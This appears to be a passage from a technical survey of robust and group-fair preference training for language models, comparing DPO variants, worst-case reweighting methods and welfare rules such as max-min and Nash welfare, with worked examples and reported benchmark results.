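| Model's probability for the recorded choice | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| DPO loss | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Weight, KL worst case, $\tau = 1$ | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Weight, chi-squared worst case, radius 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
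| Weight, Dr. DPO | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The KL weights correspond to a radius of 0.40 and raise the mean loss from 1.03 to 1.87. Halving $\tau$ would give comparison 3 a weight of 0.95.

The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. KL and chi-squared balls only reweight comparisons that are in the data, whereas a Wasserstein ball also contains altered ones, such as a slightly reworded prompt. Someone has to decide what each alteration costs, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the cost may not reflect what people consider similar. The usual shortcut replaces the worst case with a penalty on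 how quickly the loss changes when the data change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell_\theta(z_i)\|^2}.$$

### Dr. DPO and mislabelled pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted to protect DPO from comparisons that record the worse answer as the preferred one. Their method, Dr. DPO, also uses a KL ball, but it looks for the distribution on which the model's log-likelihood is highest, and so its loss lowest. The training loss is

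$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\exp(-\ell_\theta(z)/\beta')\big].$$

Each comparison's weight is proportional to $p^{1/\beta'}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded choice (*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). With the default $\beta' = 1$, the weight is proportional to $p$.

This is closer to a best case, although Wu and colleagues call it a worst case. In their toy example, reweighting raises the total log-likelihood from −1.1 to −0.2, whereas an adversary would lower it. They also state a theorem that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under every distribution in the ball. That can't be right as stated, because the ball contains the training distribution, and the Dr. DPO loss is never higher than the ordinary average loss.

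The gradients show why the reversed weighting can help. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability $p$, the DPO gradient on that pair is proportional to $1-p$, so a wrong label keeps producing a large gradient as long as the model gives it a low probability. Leaving out the normalising constants, Dr. DPO multiplies this gradient by $p$ and the KL worst case with $\tau=1$ multiplies it by $1/p$. On comparison 3, where $p=0.1$, the results are 0.9 for DPO, 0.09 for Dr. DPO and 9 for the KL worst case, so if the label is wrong, the KL worst case pushes the model towards it ten times as strongly as DPO does.

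All this relies on the model being mostly right. Before training, every comparison has the same loss and the same weight. If labels are flipped at random, the correct labels still form a pattern that the model can learn, and the flipped ones end up with higher losses. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that a high loss can also mean a correct but difficult comparison. If an attacker flips labels systematically, the model may learn the false pattern and give less weight to the correct labels that contradict it.

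Wu and colleagues tested the effect of randomly flipped preference labels on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's public preference data. The table shows the percentage of the time each model ranked the preferred answer higher on test data. The baseline rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed rate of wrong labels.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
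|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO leads DPO by 2.6 to 4.1 points. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and Dr. DPO won 56.7% of the time with clean labels and 61.7% with 40% of them flipped. Wrong labels shouldn't improve a model, so these win rates are probably quite noisy.

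They attribute the gain without added flips to errors already in the dataset. Genuine disagreement between raters could also produce this gain, because a model that discounts unusual judgements will agree with more of the test labels if those labels come from the same mix of raters.

Newer methods seem to have overtaken Dr. DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites tests in which PLC-DPO did better than Dr. DPO. It also tests its own method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Policies trained with that method on data with 10 to 30% of labels flipped won 53 to 55% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels.

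### KL and Wasserstein DPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses shifted feedback and uses the worst case in its ordinary sense. It introduces two versions of direct preference optimization, KLDPO and WDPO (W for Wasserstein).

Their temperatures for KLDPO on Llama models ranged from 0.005 to 0.1. At 0.005, an extra loss of 0.05 nats multiplies a comparison's weight by about 22,000. As the rule is written, one comparison could therefore take nearly all the weight in a batch once the losses spread out. (*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* caps each weight at 10 in its version.)

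In the first test, GPT-2 learned from simulated preferences about emotional text. A classifier scored each text for fear and anger, and the training preferences weighted fear at 0.9 and anger at 0.1. Xu and colleagues then shifted the evaluation weights towards anger. DPO did well when these weights were close to the training weights and much worse when they were further away, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed fairly stable. This was expected, but a model that had learned less about fear would also lose less as the weight on fear fell. A comparison with DPO under a stronger KL penalty would have been useful.

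The second test used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 qualities separately. The training preferences came from the average of two scores, such as truthfulness and complexity. The evaluation used five scores, three of which were not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five, including the two used in training, so some of the gain may come from better training in general.

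The third test didn't involve a change in preferences. Xu and colleagues trained on ArmoRM's overall score and measured accuracy on six standard benchmarks (in per cent):

| Benchmark | 1B, DPO | 1B, KLDPO | 3B, DPO | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 48 | 56 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 75 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 35 | 36 | 45 | 46 | 50 | 51 |
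| MATH (competition problems) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 35 | 32 | 36 | 35 | 44 | 36 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 17 | 18 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 37 |

The two largest gains, 19 points each, are in instruction following at 3B and mathematics at 8B. However, the 8B model scored only 3% in mathematics with DPO, below the 1B model's 8%. The DPO training at 8B had evidently gone wrong, so KLDPO may have scored higher only because it did less damage to the original model. On multi-step reasoning, the 8B model scored 8 points lower with KLDPO than with DPO.

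In their theory, robustness also slows estimation. For log-linear policies, they prove that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error would take 16 times as many comparisons, instead of four times as many.

### Regression on relative rewards

Sahu and Wells remove this price for a different training method called REBEL, at least for the KL and Wasserstein versions. In each round, the current model writes two answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them $r_1$ and $r_2$. Let $d$ be the change in the log-probability of the first answer minus that of the second since the start of the round. The loss is a squared error,

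$$\Big(\frac{d}{\eta} - (r_1 - r_2)\Big)^2,$$

with a step size $\eta$. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.7 and $\eta = 1$, the model should raise the first answer's log-probability by 0.5 relative to the second's. The robust versions apply a KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein ball to these errors. Sahu and Wells's introduction extends the better error rate to KLDPO and WDPO, though their conclusion offers a similar extension to DPO only as a conjecture.

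(Their printed formula for the chi-squared worst case has lost a term. For a radius below one half, it has no lower bound.)

They repeated the tests with emotions and with ArmoRM's separate scores, and found the chi-squared version the most stable. They also trained on ArmoRM's judgements and tested on human comparisons from the Anthropic data, with no training on that dataset. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which training moved the model towards the answer people had preferred:

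| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The chi-squared ball adds 3.0 to 3.5 points to ordinary REBEL, with reported margins of 1.1 to 1.5 points on each figure. This result is more convincing than those from the simulated shifts because the test labels come from people, but a single reward model supplies all the training feedback. If that model has averaged away a minority's preferences, reweighting its scores won't recover them.

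### Uncertainty about the labels alone

A ball around the whole dataset lets the adversary emphasise odd prompts and answers as well as disputed judgements. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that this is too cautious, since developers control the prompts and answers. Its method, DPO-PRO, allows uncertainty only about the share $q$ of people who prefer the first answer. The adversary may replace $q$ with any $p$ that satisfies

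$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \varepsilon.$$

The worst $p$ is $q + \sqrt{\varepsilon q(1-q)}$ or $q - \sqrt{\varepsilon q(1-q)}$, whichever gives the model the higher loss, clipped to between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the range runs from 0.805 to 0.995, and the safest prediction is 80.5%, the value closest to even. At the same $\varepsilon$, the range includes 50% for any split closer than about 65 to 35, such as $q = 0.6$, so the safest prediction is no preference. DPO-PRO therefore makes the model less confident where people disagree. If each pair has only one vote, $q$ is 0 or 1, the range shrinks to a point, and the method is the same as DPO.

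The main test used Phi-3-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, on the UltraFeedback dataset, with preference probabilities from a reward model. The researchers added noise by moving each probability towards its opposite. These are the win rates (in per cent) against the dataset's preferred answers:

| Method | Reward model judges: no noise | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.6 | GPT-4o mini judges: no noise | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.6 |
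|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

The paper's text reports that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level when the reward model judged, but Dr. DPO did best at a noise level of 0.3 with both judges. DPO-PRO's advantage is clearest at 0.6, where a unanimous preference becomes a 40 to 60 split against the preferred response, so a model that learns those labels well will get worse. With a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO treats such a split as inconclusive and learns little from it, so its advantage there comes mostly from ignoring bad data.

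In the other test, Llama 3 8B wrote formulas for deciding which mothers should get calls from a maternal health programme. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With noise of 0.3, they won 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9% respectively. Both robust methods apparently did much better with noisier labels, which is hard to believe.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends uncertainty about labels to rankings of several answers. The worst-case ranking lists the answers from the model's lowest score to its highest, so the method doesn't have to search every possible order. In the paper's experiments, the method largely preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones.

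### Weighting parts of an answer

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply the worst case within answers. They build on reinforced token optimisation (RTO), which gives the model a reward for every token. They cut each answer into at most eight spans at tokens the model found unlikely, and use a KL or chi-squared ball to give more weight to spans with a high loss. At the start of each update, the loss is high where an answer turned out worse than expected, so the method concentrates on discouraging weak passages. (*PORT* (2026) also weights tokens, as a defence against noisy feedback.)

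Their shifts are in the format, language and difficulty of the prompts. With Llama 3 8B trained on mathematics, accuracy (in per cent) was:

| Test | RTO | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic, closest to training) | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K with a request to reason step by step | 74.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
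| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

The gain is largest on the test closest to the training data and only 0.8 to 1.6 points when the language changes. Each result comes from one training run. With Qwen3 8B on code, the robust versions beat RTO by 8 to 10 points on one benchmark, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning did about as well there.

### Simulated shifts and real users

None of these experiments took training feedback from one population of people and test feedback from another. Random flips imitate careless raters. Changing the weights on fear and anger, or on ArmoRM's scores, imitates users who weigh known qualities differently. Many of those qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness, tend to improve together, whereas real users may want opposite things. Real users also write different prompts. Jian and Yang note that earlier robust versions of DPO don't model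 shifts in groups, prompts and preferences together.

A KL or chi-squared ball also contains only reweightings of the judgements in the data, so training against it can prepare a model for a new mix of existing opinions, but not for users whose opinions are missing from the data.

### What a minority of unknown size can count on

Suppose a group supplied a share $a$ of the comparisons. Dropping everyone else's comparisons multiplies the weight of the group's own by $1/a$. The resulting distribution is at a KL distance of $\ln(1/a)$ from the full data and a chi-squared distance of $1/a - 1$:

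| Group's share of the data | KL radius needed | Chi-squared radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 4 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 9 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 99 |

With a KL radius of 2.30, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the mean training loss of every group that supplied at least 10% of the comparisons. Like the sentence-level CVaR of 2019, this method needs no group labels, but the developer must choose a minimum group size, and smaller groups have no such guarantee. The KL ball also contains the tenth of the data with the most mistakes, so the bound may be too high to be very useful.

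Radii used in practice can be far smaller. Jin and colleagues used 0.01 for KL divergence and 0.1 for chi-squared. If these radii were applied to groups of people, they would cover only groups that supplied at least 99% of the data for KL or 91% for chi-squared, so no minority would have a guarantee. Methods that use a fixed temperature don't set a radius.

Even a wide ball offers a limited kind of protection. Suppose 80% of people always prefer the first of two answers, 20% always prefer the second, and the model doesn't know who is asking. With unlimited data on this question, the methods lead to these predictions:

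| Method | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| KL worst case, radius 1.61 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 67% | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | towards 100% | towards 0 | no limit |

Dr. DPO pushes the prediction as high as it can go because its objective here improves steadily as the prediction rises. That is the right outcome only if the 20% are mistakes rather than the preferences of people with a different view, and the data look the same in both cases. Training against the KL worst case cuts the minority's loss by more than half, but its prediction of 50% means only that the starting model's balance between the two answers is unchanged.

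## Tests across user groups, 2024 to 2026

MaxMin-RLHF and group robust DPO both did better than ordinary training in their first tests, but one method's tests used simulated raters and the other's did not include balanced sampling as a baseline. In several later studies that compared worst-case training with plain averages and equal mixtures, the strict worst-case objective did no better than the simpler method, even for the worst-served group.

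### Mixing finished models

One alternative to max-min reinforcement learning is to train a separate model for each set of preferences and then mix the models. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, multiply the models' probabilities, each raised to a power:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ sum to one. The algorithm finds them with the same kind of multiplicative update as group DRO, using answers sampled from the starting model, so it needs no further reinforcement learning. However, it has to keep all the separate models in memory.

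Before taking a minimum, MPO subtracts $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(r_k/\beta)]$ from each reward, which cancels any arbitrary shift. If $\pi_k$ is the best policy for reward $k$, the max-min objective then simplifies to

$$\min_\pi \max_k \; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

The mixture should therefore be as close as possible to whichever separate model is furthest from it. Apart from a factor of $\beta$, this distance is the alignment gap that Chakraborty and colleagues analysed but didn't use as a training objective.

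Suppose one group's model gives the first of two answers 95% of the time, and another group's model gives it 30% of the time. The compromise gives it 70% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.33 from each model. The 70% is closer to 95% than to 30% because the first group's preference is more lopsided.

In the main experiment, the "groups" were three aims (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) rather than people. Wang, Gui and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) to compare MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and Reward Soups, which mixes the three separate models equally. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the starting model's. With a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.5$), the lowest of the three win rates was 53.1% for MPO, 50.0% for Reward Soups and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), the figures were 46.3%, 44.8% and 44.6%, in the same order.

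MaxMin-RLHF had a lower minimum than equal weights, even though it is designed to maximise the minimum. With the strong penalty, even a model trained only for helpfulness had a higher minimum (47.6%) than MaxMin-RLHF. The comparison is imperfect because MaxMin-RLHF used reinforcement learning with three ready-made reward models, whereas the separate models were trained with DPO. But the researchers had standardised MaxMin-RLHF's rewards, so an arbitrary zero point probably doesn't explain its lower score.

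### One answer for many groups

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, used opinion surveys of different groups of people. The groups were countries in some runs and US demographic groups, such as Protestants, men and people earning over $100,000, in others. A small language model is given a multiple-choice question and predicts either the share of people choosing each option or the order of the options. The prompt doesn't name a group, so a single prediction has to suit everyone. A separate model, fitted to the surveys, estimates each group's answers, and the group's reward measures how well the prediction matches that estimate.

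The researchers trained with the average of the group rewards, with the lowest group reward, and with their own adaptive weights. The adaptive method keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's reward and sets the group's weight in proportion to $\exp((1-h_g)/0.1)$. A group averaging 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of a group averaging 0.9, but no group's weight falls to zero.

On the ranking task, training on the lowest reward helped the worst group in all six settings, by 0.3 to 6.1 points out of 100 compared with training on the average reward. On the task of predicting shares, it made almost no difference for the two larger models. Its apparent 8-point gain across countries with the smallest model arose only because average training had gone wrong, leaving the worst country at 70.6, below the untrained model's 72.3.

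The adaptive weights did better than averaging for the worst group in all these settings, and usually raised the average score too. The higher average is odd, since average training already maximises the average reward. Part of that gain probably comes from chance or easier optimisation. The abstract's figure of up to 28% for worst-group improvement matches a rise from 0.359 to 0.461 in one ranking test, but the model had scored 0.434 before any training.

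### Different answers for different groups

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* tested its method, which can vary its answers by group, on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Each person in the training data contributed one comparison, simulated from the ratings. The method learned how often to serve each coffee to members of six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home.

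The score, distortion, is the welfare a group would get from its own best fixed mix of coffees divided by the welfare it actually gets. For the worst-served group it was 1.08, compared with 1.25 when the same algorithm learned a single mix for everyone and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. The single mix raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, and the worst-served group would have been better off with random serving.

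The study is good evidence that averaging can hurt groups of real people, but it didn't train a language model. Also, the improvement comes from serving groups differently, which a single max-min policy can't do.

The table gives the changes in points, except in the last row. "Best-served" means the group or aim that did best under the baseline.

| Comparison | Groups | Raters | Model | Worst group | Average | Best-served group |
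|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF against equal mix, weak penalty | Three aims | Human comparisons, AI judges | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.2 | −2.8 | −3.3 |
| MaxMin-RLHF against equal mix, strong penalty | Three aims | As above | Qwen 2.5 7B | −3.9 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| MPO against equal mix, weak penalty | Three aims | As above | Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.5 | −2.4 | −6.3 |
| MPO against equal mix, strong penalty | Three aims | As above | Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.1 | +3.2 | −0.6 |
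| Lowest reward against average, ranking | Countries | Estimates from real surveys | Three models, 0.6B to 3B | +1.4 to +6.1 | −7.5 to +0.6 | Charts only |
| Lowest reward against average, ranking | US groups | As above | Three models, 0.6B to 3B | +0.3 to +2.7 | −4.1 to +0.4 | Charts only |
| Lowest reward against average, shares | Countries and US groups | As above | Gemma 2B, Llama 3B | −1.3 to +0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | Charts only |
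| Separate mixes against one mix | Coffee drinkers | Real ratings, simulated comparisons | None | Distortion 1.25 to 1.08 | Better | Better |

### Data that records who the raters were

Better data for such tests exist. PRISM contains conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models, and demographic details about each person, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes. DICES is a similar dataset of judgements about whether a chatbot's answers are safe, and Community Alignment contains people's choices between answers. The experiments described here with MaxMin-RLHF, group robust DPO, MPO and APPA used none of the three, so there is little direct evidence on whether group weights help the people in these datasets.

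Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues come closest in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), using the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators. They model each person's preferences as a linear function of an answer's features, and measure welfare relative to choosing between two answers at random. If someone values the first answer 2 units more than the second, their welfare is 0.8 under a model that picks the first answer 90% of the time, and −0.8 under one that picks it 10% of the time.

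Both RLHF and maximising average welfare harmed some of the annotators. Setting a floor on welfare protected them but lowered the average. Max-min protection is the special case in which the floor is set as high as possible.

Other data show disagreement between and within demographic groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that people aged 50 and over judged politeness differently from younger people, especially in texts with polite closings or offers to answer questions.

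*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) studied the spread of opinion within a country. It compared a model's spread of views with the population's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For American opinions and a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the divergence was 0.352 with DPO, 0.122 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.068 with the paper's own method. In one example, DPO favoured the most common view, held by 56% of people, while the paper's method produced a view held by 8%. This single answer is weaker evidence than the overall scores, because a faithful model should express that view only about 8% of the time. If DPO favours the majority inside each country, giving a country more weight may do little for its minorities.

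### Groups that hide larger differences

Suppose a model satisfies 90% of young people and 50% of older people in each of two countries, and half of each country's population is young. Both countries then have a satisfaction rate of 70%, so group weights based on country do not correct the 40-point gap between the age groups.

The survey data in *APPA* suggest this worry is realistic. Before training, Gemma 2B's predictions scored 78.3 on average across countries and 77.3 for the lowest-scoring country. On the same scale, they scored 76.3 on average across US demographic groups and 65.8 for the lowest-scoring group. The gap between the average and the lowest score was therefore about ten times as large among US groups as among countries. The exact ratio means little, because the two surveys ask different questions and the model that estimated each group's answers may have made countries look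 more alike than they are.

Splitting people into finer groups leaves less data for each group. PRISM has an average of only 20 participants per country, so dividing each country into two age bands and two genders would leave about five people in each group.

Overlapping groups are a partial solution, since the same person can count towards one group for country and another for age. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* proves a bound on how strongly a group could prefer some other fixed mix of answers to the learned policy. The bound grows slowly with the number of groups, as the square root of a logarithm, but it also scales as one over the square root of the group's share of the population. Adding a few broad groups therefore raises the bound only slightly, while a group with 1% of the people has a bound about ten times as large as the bound for everyone. The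 guarantee also covers only the listed groups, so a policy could serve women and older people well on average but older women badly.

### Small groups and chance

A group with few comparisons has a noisy average loss, and a worst-case method looks for the highest loss. Suppose a model serves ten groups equally well, with a true mean loss of 0.60, and individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.4. Nine groups have 2,000 comparisons each and one has 25. The standard error of the mean is 0.009 for the large groups and 0.08 for the small one. The small group will have the highest measured loss about 43% of the time, compared with 10% if all the groups were the same size. (It will also have the lowest loss about 43% of the time, and then a worst-case method will tend to ignore it.)

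If training keeps returning to the same 25 comparisons, the error doesn't average out. Suppose the small group's measured loss is 0.08 too high and the differences between groups stay constant. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, the basic group DRO loop gives this group 86% of the weight after 100 updates. A large network may also memorise the 25 comparisons, and the group's weight then falls even if the model still serves new members badly. Measuring the losses on held-out comparisons avoids the memorisation problem, but the error from reusing a small sample remains.

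Smoothing over time, as APPA does, removes noise between batches. It can't correct an error that comes from having asked too few people.

Max-min alignment also works less well when groups are small, as in the film-review tests by Mukherjee and colleagues. They ran another test on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A simulated majority wanted short, correct solutions, and a minority wanted long, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.415.

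| Minority's share of the data | Separate reward models | Reward models with shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped when the minority was small, but separate models did better once it supplied 15% of the data. The two groups had little in common beyond wanting correct answers, so shared features may have pulled the minority's rewards towards the majority's. The separate models' scores don't rise steadily with more data, which suggests that chance affected them a good deal.

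The direct remedy is to collect more feedback from small groups. In synthetic tests, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* combined AI labels with a limited number of human labels. Spreading the human labels uniformly over the data worked badly when the minority was small or the AI made more mistakes on that group. Directing them where they were most needed gave more precise estimates for the minority and slightly less precise ones for the majority.

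*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a similar idea to preference training by choosing whose feedback to collect based on the expected gain in welfare across groups. Its guarantee takes the estimated gains as given, so a bad estimate for a small group could still lead to collecting feedback from the wrong people.

### Raising the worst group or lowering the others

A smaller gap between groups can mean that the worst-served group gained, that the others lost, or both. Here are three possible results of replacing average training, for two groups of equal size:

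| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 80 | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| Result 1 | 78 | 68 | 10 | 73 |
| Result 2 | 68 | 58 | 10 | 63 |
| Result 3 | 70 | 64 | 6 | 67 |

Results 1 and 2 have the same gap, but group B gained 8 points in the first and lost 2 in the second. Result 2 is levelling down, since both groups are worse off. Result 3 has the smallest gap, and whether it is an improvement depends on how one weighs B's 4 points against A's 10.

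*APPA* contains a real example. With Gemma 2B and countries as groups, training on the lowest reward scored 0.9995 on the paper's fairness index, which is 1 when all groups have equal rewards, and average training scored 0.9695. By this measure the worst-case method was clearly fairer. But the worst country's score was 80.8 instead of 81.2, and the average was 83.4 instead of 83.9. (The index was also almost exactly 0.030 lower with average training for all three models. That is a strange coincidence for separate training runs, so the index deserves some caution.)

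The variance penalty in group invariant learning rewards making results worse for the better-served groups. A pure worst-case objective doesn't, but it ignores those groups' losses until one of them becomes the highest.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports enough to separate the worst group's gain from the best group's loss, though the task was predicting people's incomes, not language modeling. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 48 points, from 8% to 56%, and reduced the range between groups from over 90 points to 26. Adding the range to the lowest accuracy gives the highest, which fell by about 16 points, from at least 98% to about 82%.

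To tell a real gain from levelling down, we need to compare each group's score on new data with its scores under the starting model and a model trained with balanced sampling. The worst-group score alone isn't enough, because the worst group can change. If group B rises from 60 to 75 while group A falls from 80 to 62, the worst-group score rises from 60 to 62 even though A has lost 18 points. Each score also needs a margin of error, particularly for small groups, where a gain of a few points can easily be due to chance.

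## Is the worst-off group the right target? Social choice and personalisation, 2023 to 2026

A max-min method can work exactly as intended and still choose something that most people would reject. Suppose 90% of a model's users belong to one group and 10% to another, and developers have to pick one style of answer for everyone. The table gives each style's value to a member of each group, on a common scale that preference comparisons alone can't provide:

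| | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average over people | Product of the two values | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 20 | 2 |
| Style B | 7 | 4 | 6.7 | 28 | 4 |
| Style C | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 4.2 |

Maximising the average selects A, maximising the product (known as Nash welfare) selects B, and max-min selects C. Under C, 90 people in every hundred each get 2.8 points less than under B, and the other ten each get 0.2 points more.

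### Three welfare rules

The argument for maximising average welfare is that a point of welfare counts the same whoever receives it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) treat a high average as the minimum that a method for diverse users should achieve, and ask whether current methods reach it. But a high average can hide a badly served group, as it does with style A.

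Chakraborty and colleagues adopted an egalitarian standard, under which the larger group's size doesn't justify leaving the smaller one with 2 points when it could have 4.2. The weakness of max-min is that it gives no weight to other groups' losses unless those groups become the worst-off.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, make the Nash product their main example because it rewards gains in total welfare but is sensitive to low values. It also rises whenever any group gains and the others don't lose, so under the policy that maximises it, no group can gain unless another loses. Whether the product rises depends on the proportional change for each group. Moving from A to B raises it, because the majority loses 30% but the minority gains 100%. Moving from B to C lowers it, because the majority loses 40% and the minority gains only 5%.

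The unit in which we measure each group's welfare doesn't affect how the products rank, since doubling the minority's values doubles all three. The zero point can affect the ranking. If we add 10 to every value, the products become 240, 238 and 202, and A has the highest. Zhong and colleagues fix the zero by assumption and acknowledge that another choice may lead to a different policy.

The product in the table also gives the two groups equal weight, although their sizes differ. If each person gets equal weight instead, style A scores $10^{0.9} \times 2^{0.1} = 8.5$, compared with 6.6 for B and 4.2 for C. So the choice between weighting groups equally and weighting people equally can matter as much as the choice of rule.

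All three rules belong to one family. For $M$ groups with values $v_1,\dots,v_M$, it is

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the average over groups, the limit $\alpha \to 0$ gives the Nash rule, and the limit $\alpha \to -\infty$ gives max-min. In the example, A wins when $\alpha$ is above about 0.62, B wins between about −14 and 0.62, and C wins only below about −14, so someone can care a great deal about inequality and still choose B.

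### The rule hidden in ordinary preference training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule ordinary preference training implicitly follows. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the less harmful one.

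They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, but most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else. Suppose 20% of students gain 10 points from the information and 80% lose 1 point. Showing it raises average welfare by 1.2 points. But if everyone votes for the answer that suits them, the one with the information wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Adding Bradley–Terry noise to the votes raises that share to only 42%.

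Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another answer chosen at random. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The two rankings can differ when a few people care much more than the rest. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

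Max-min doesn't necessarily help the low-income students. If we count only what the information adds, showing it gives them 10 and the majority −1, while hiding it gives both groups 0. Under max-min we would therefore hide it, because showing it makes the slightly inconvenienced majority the worst-off group. We would show it only if we counted the students' whole situation, in which those with low incomes start further behind. A defender of max-min would probably want this second measure, but reward models don't include it.

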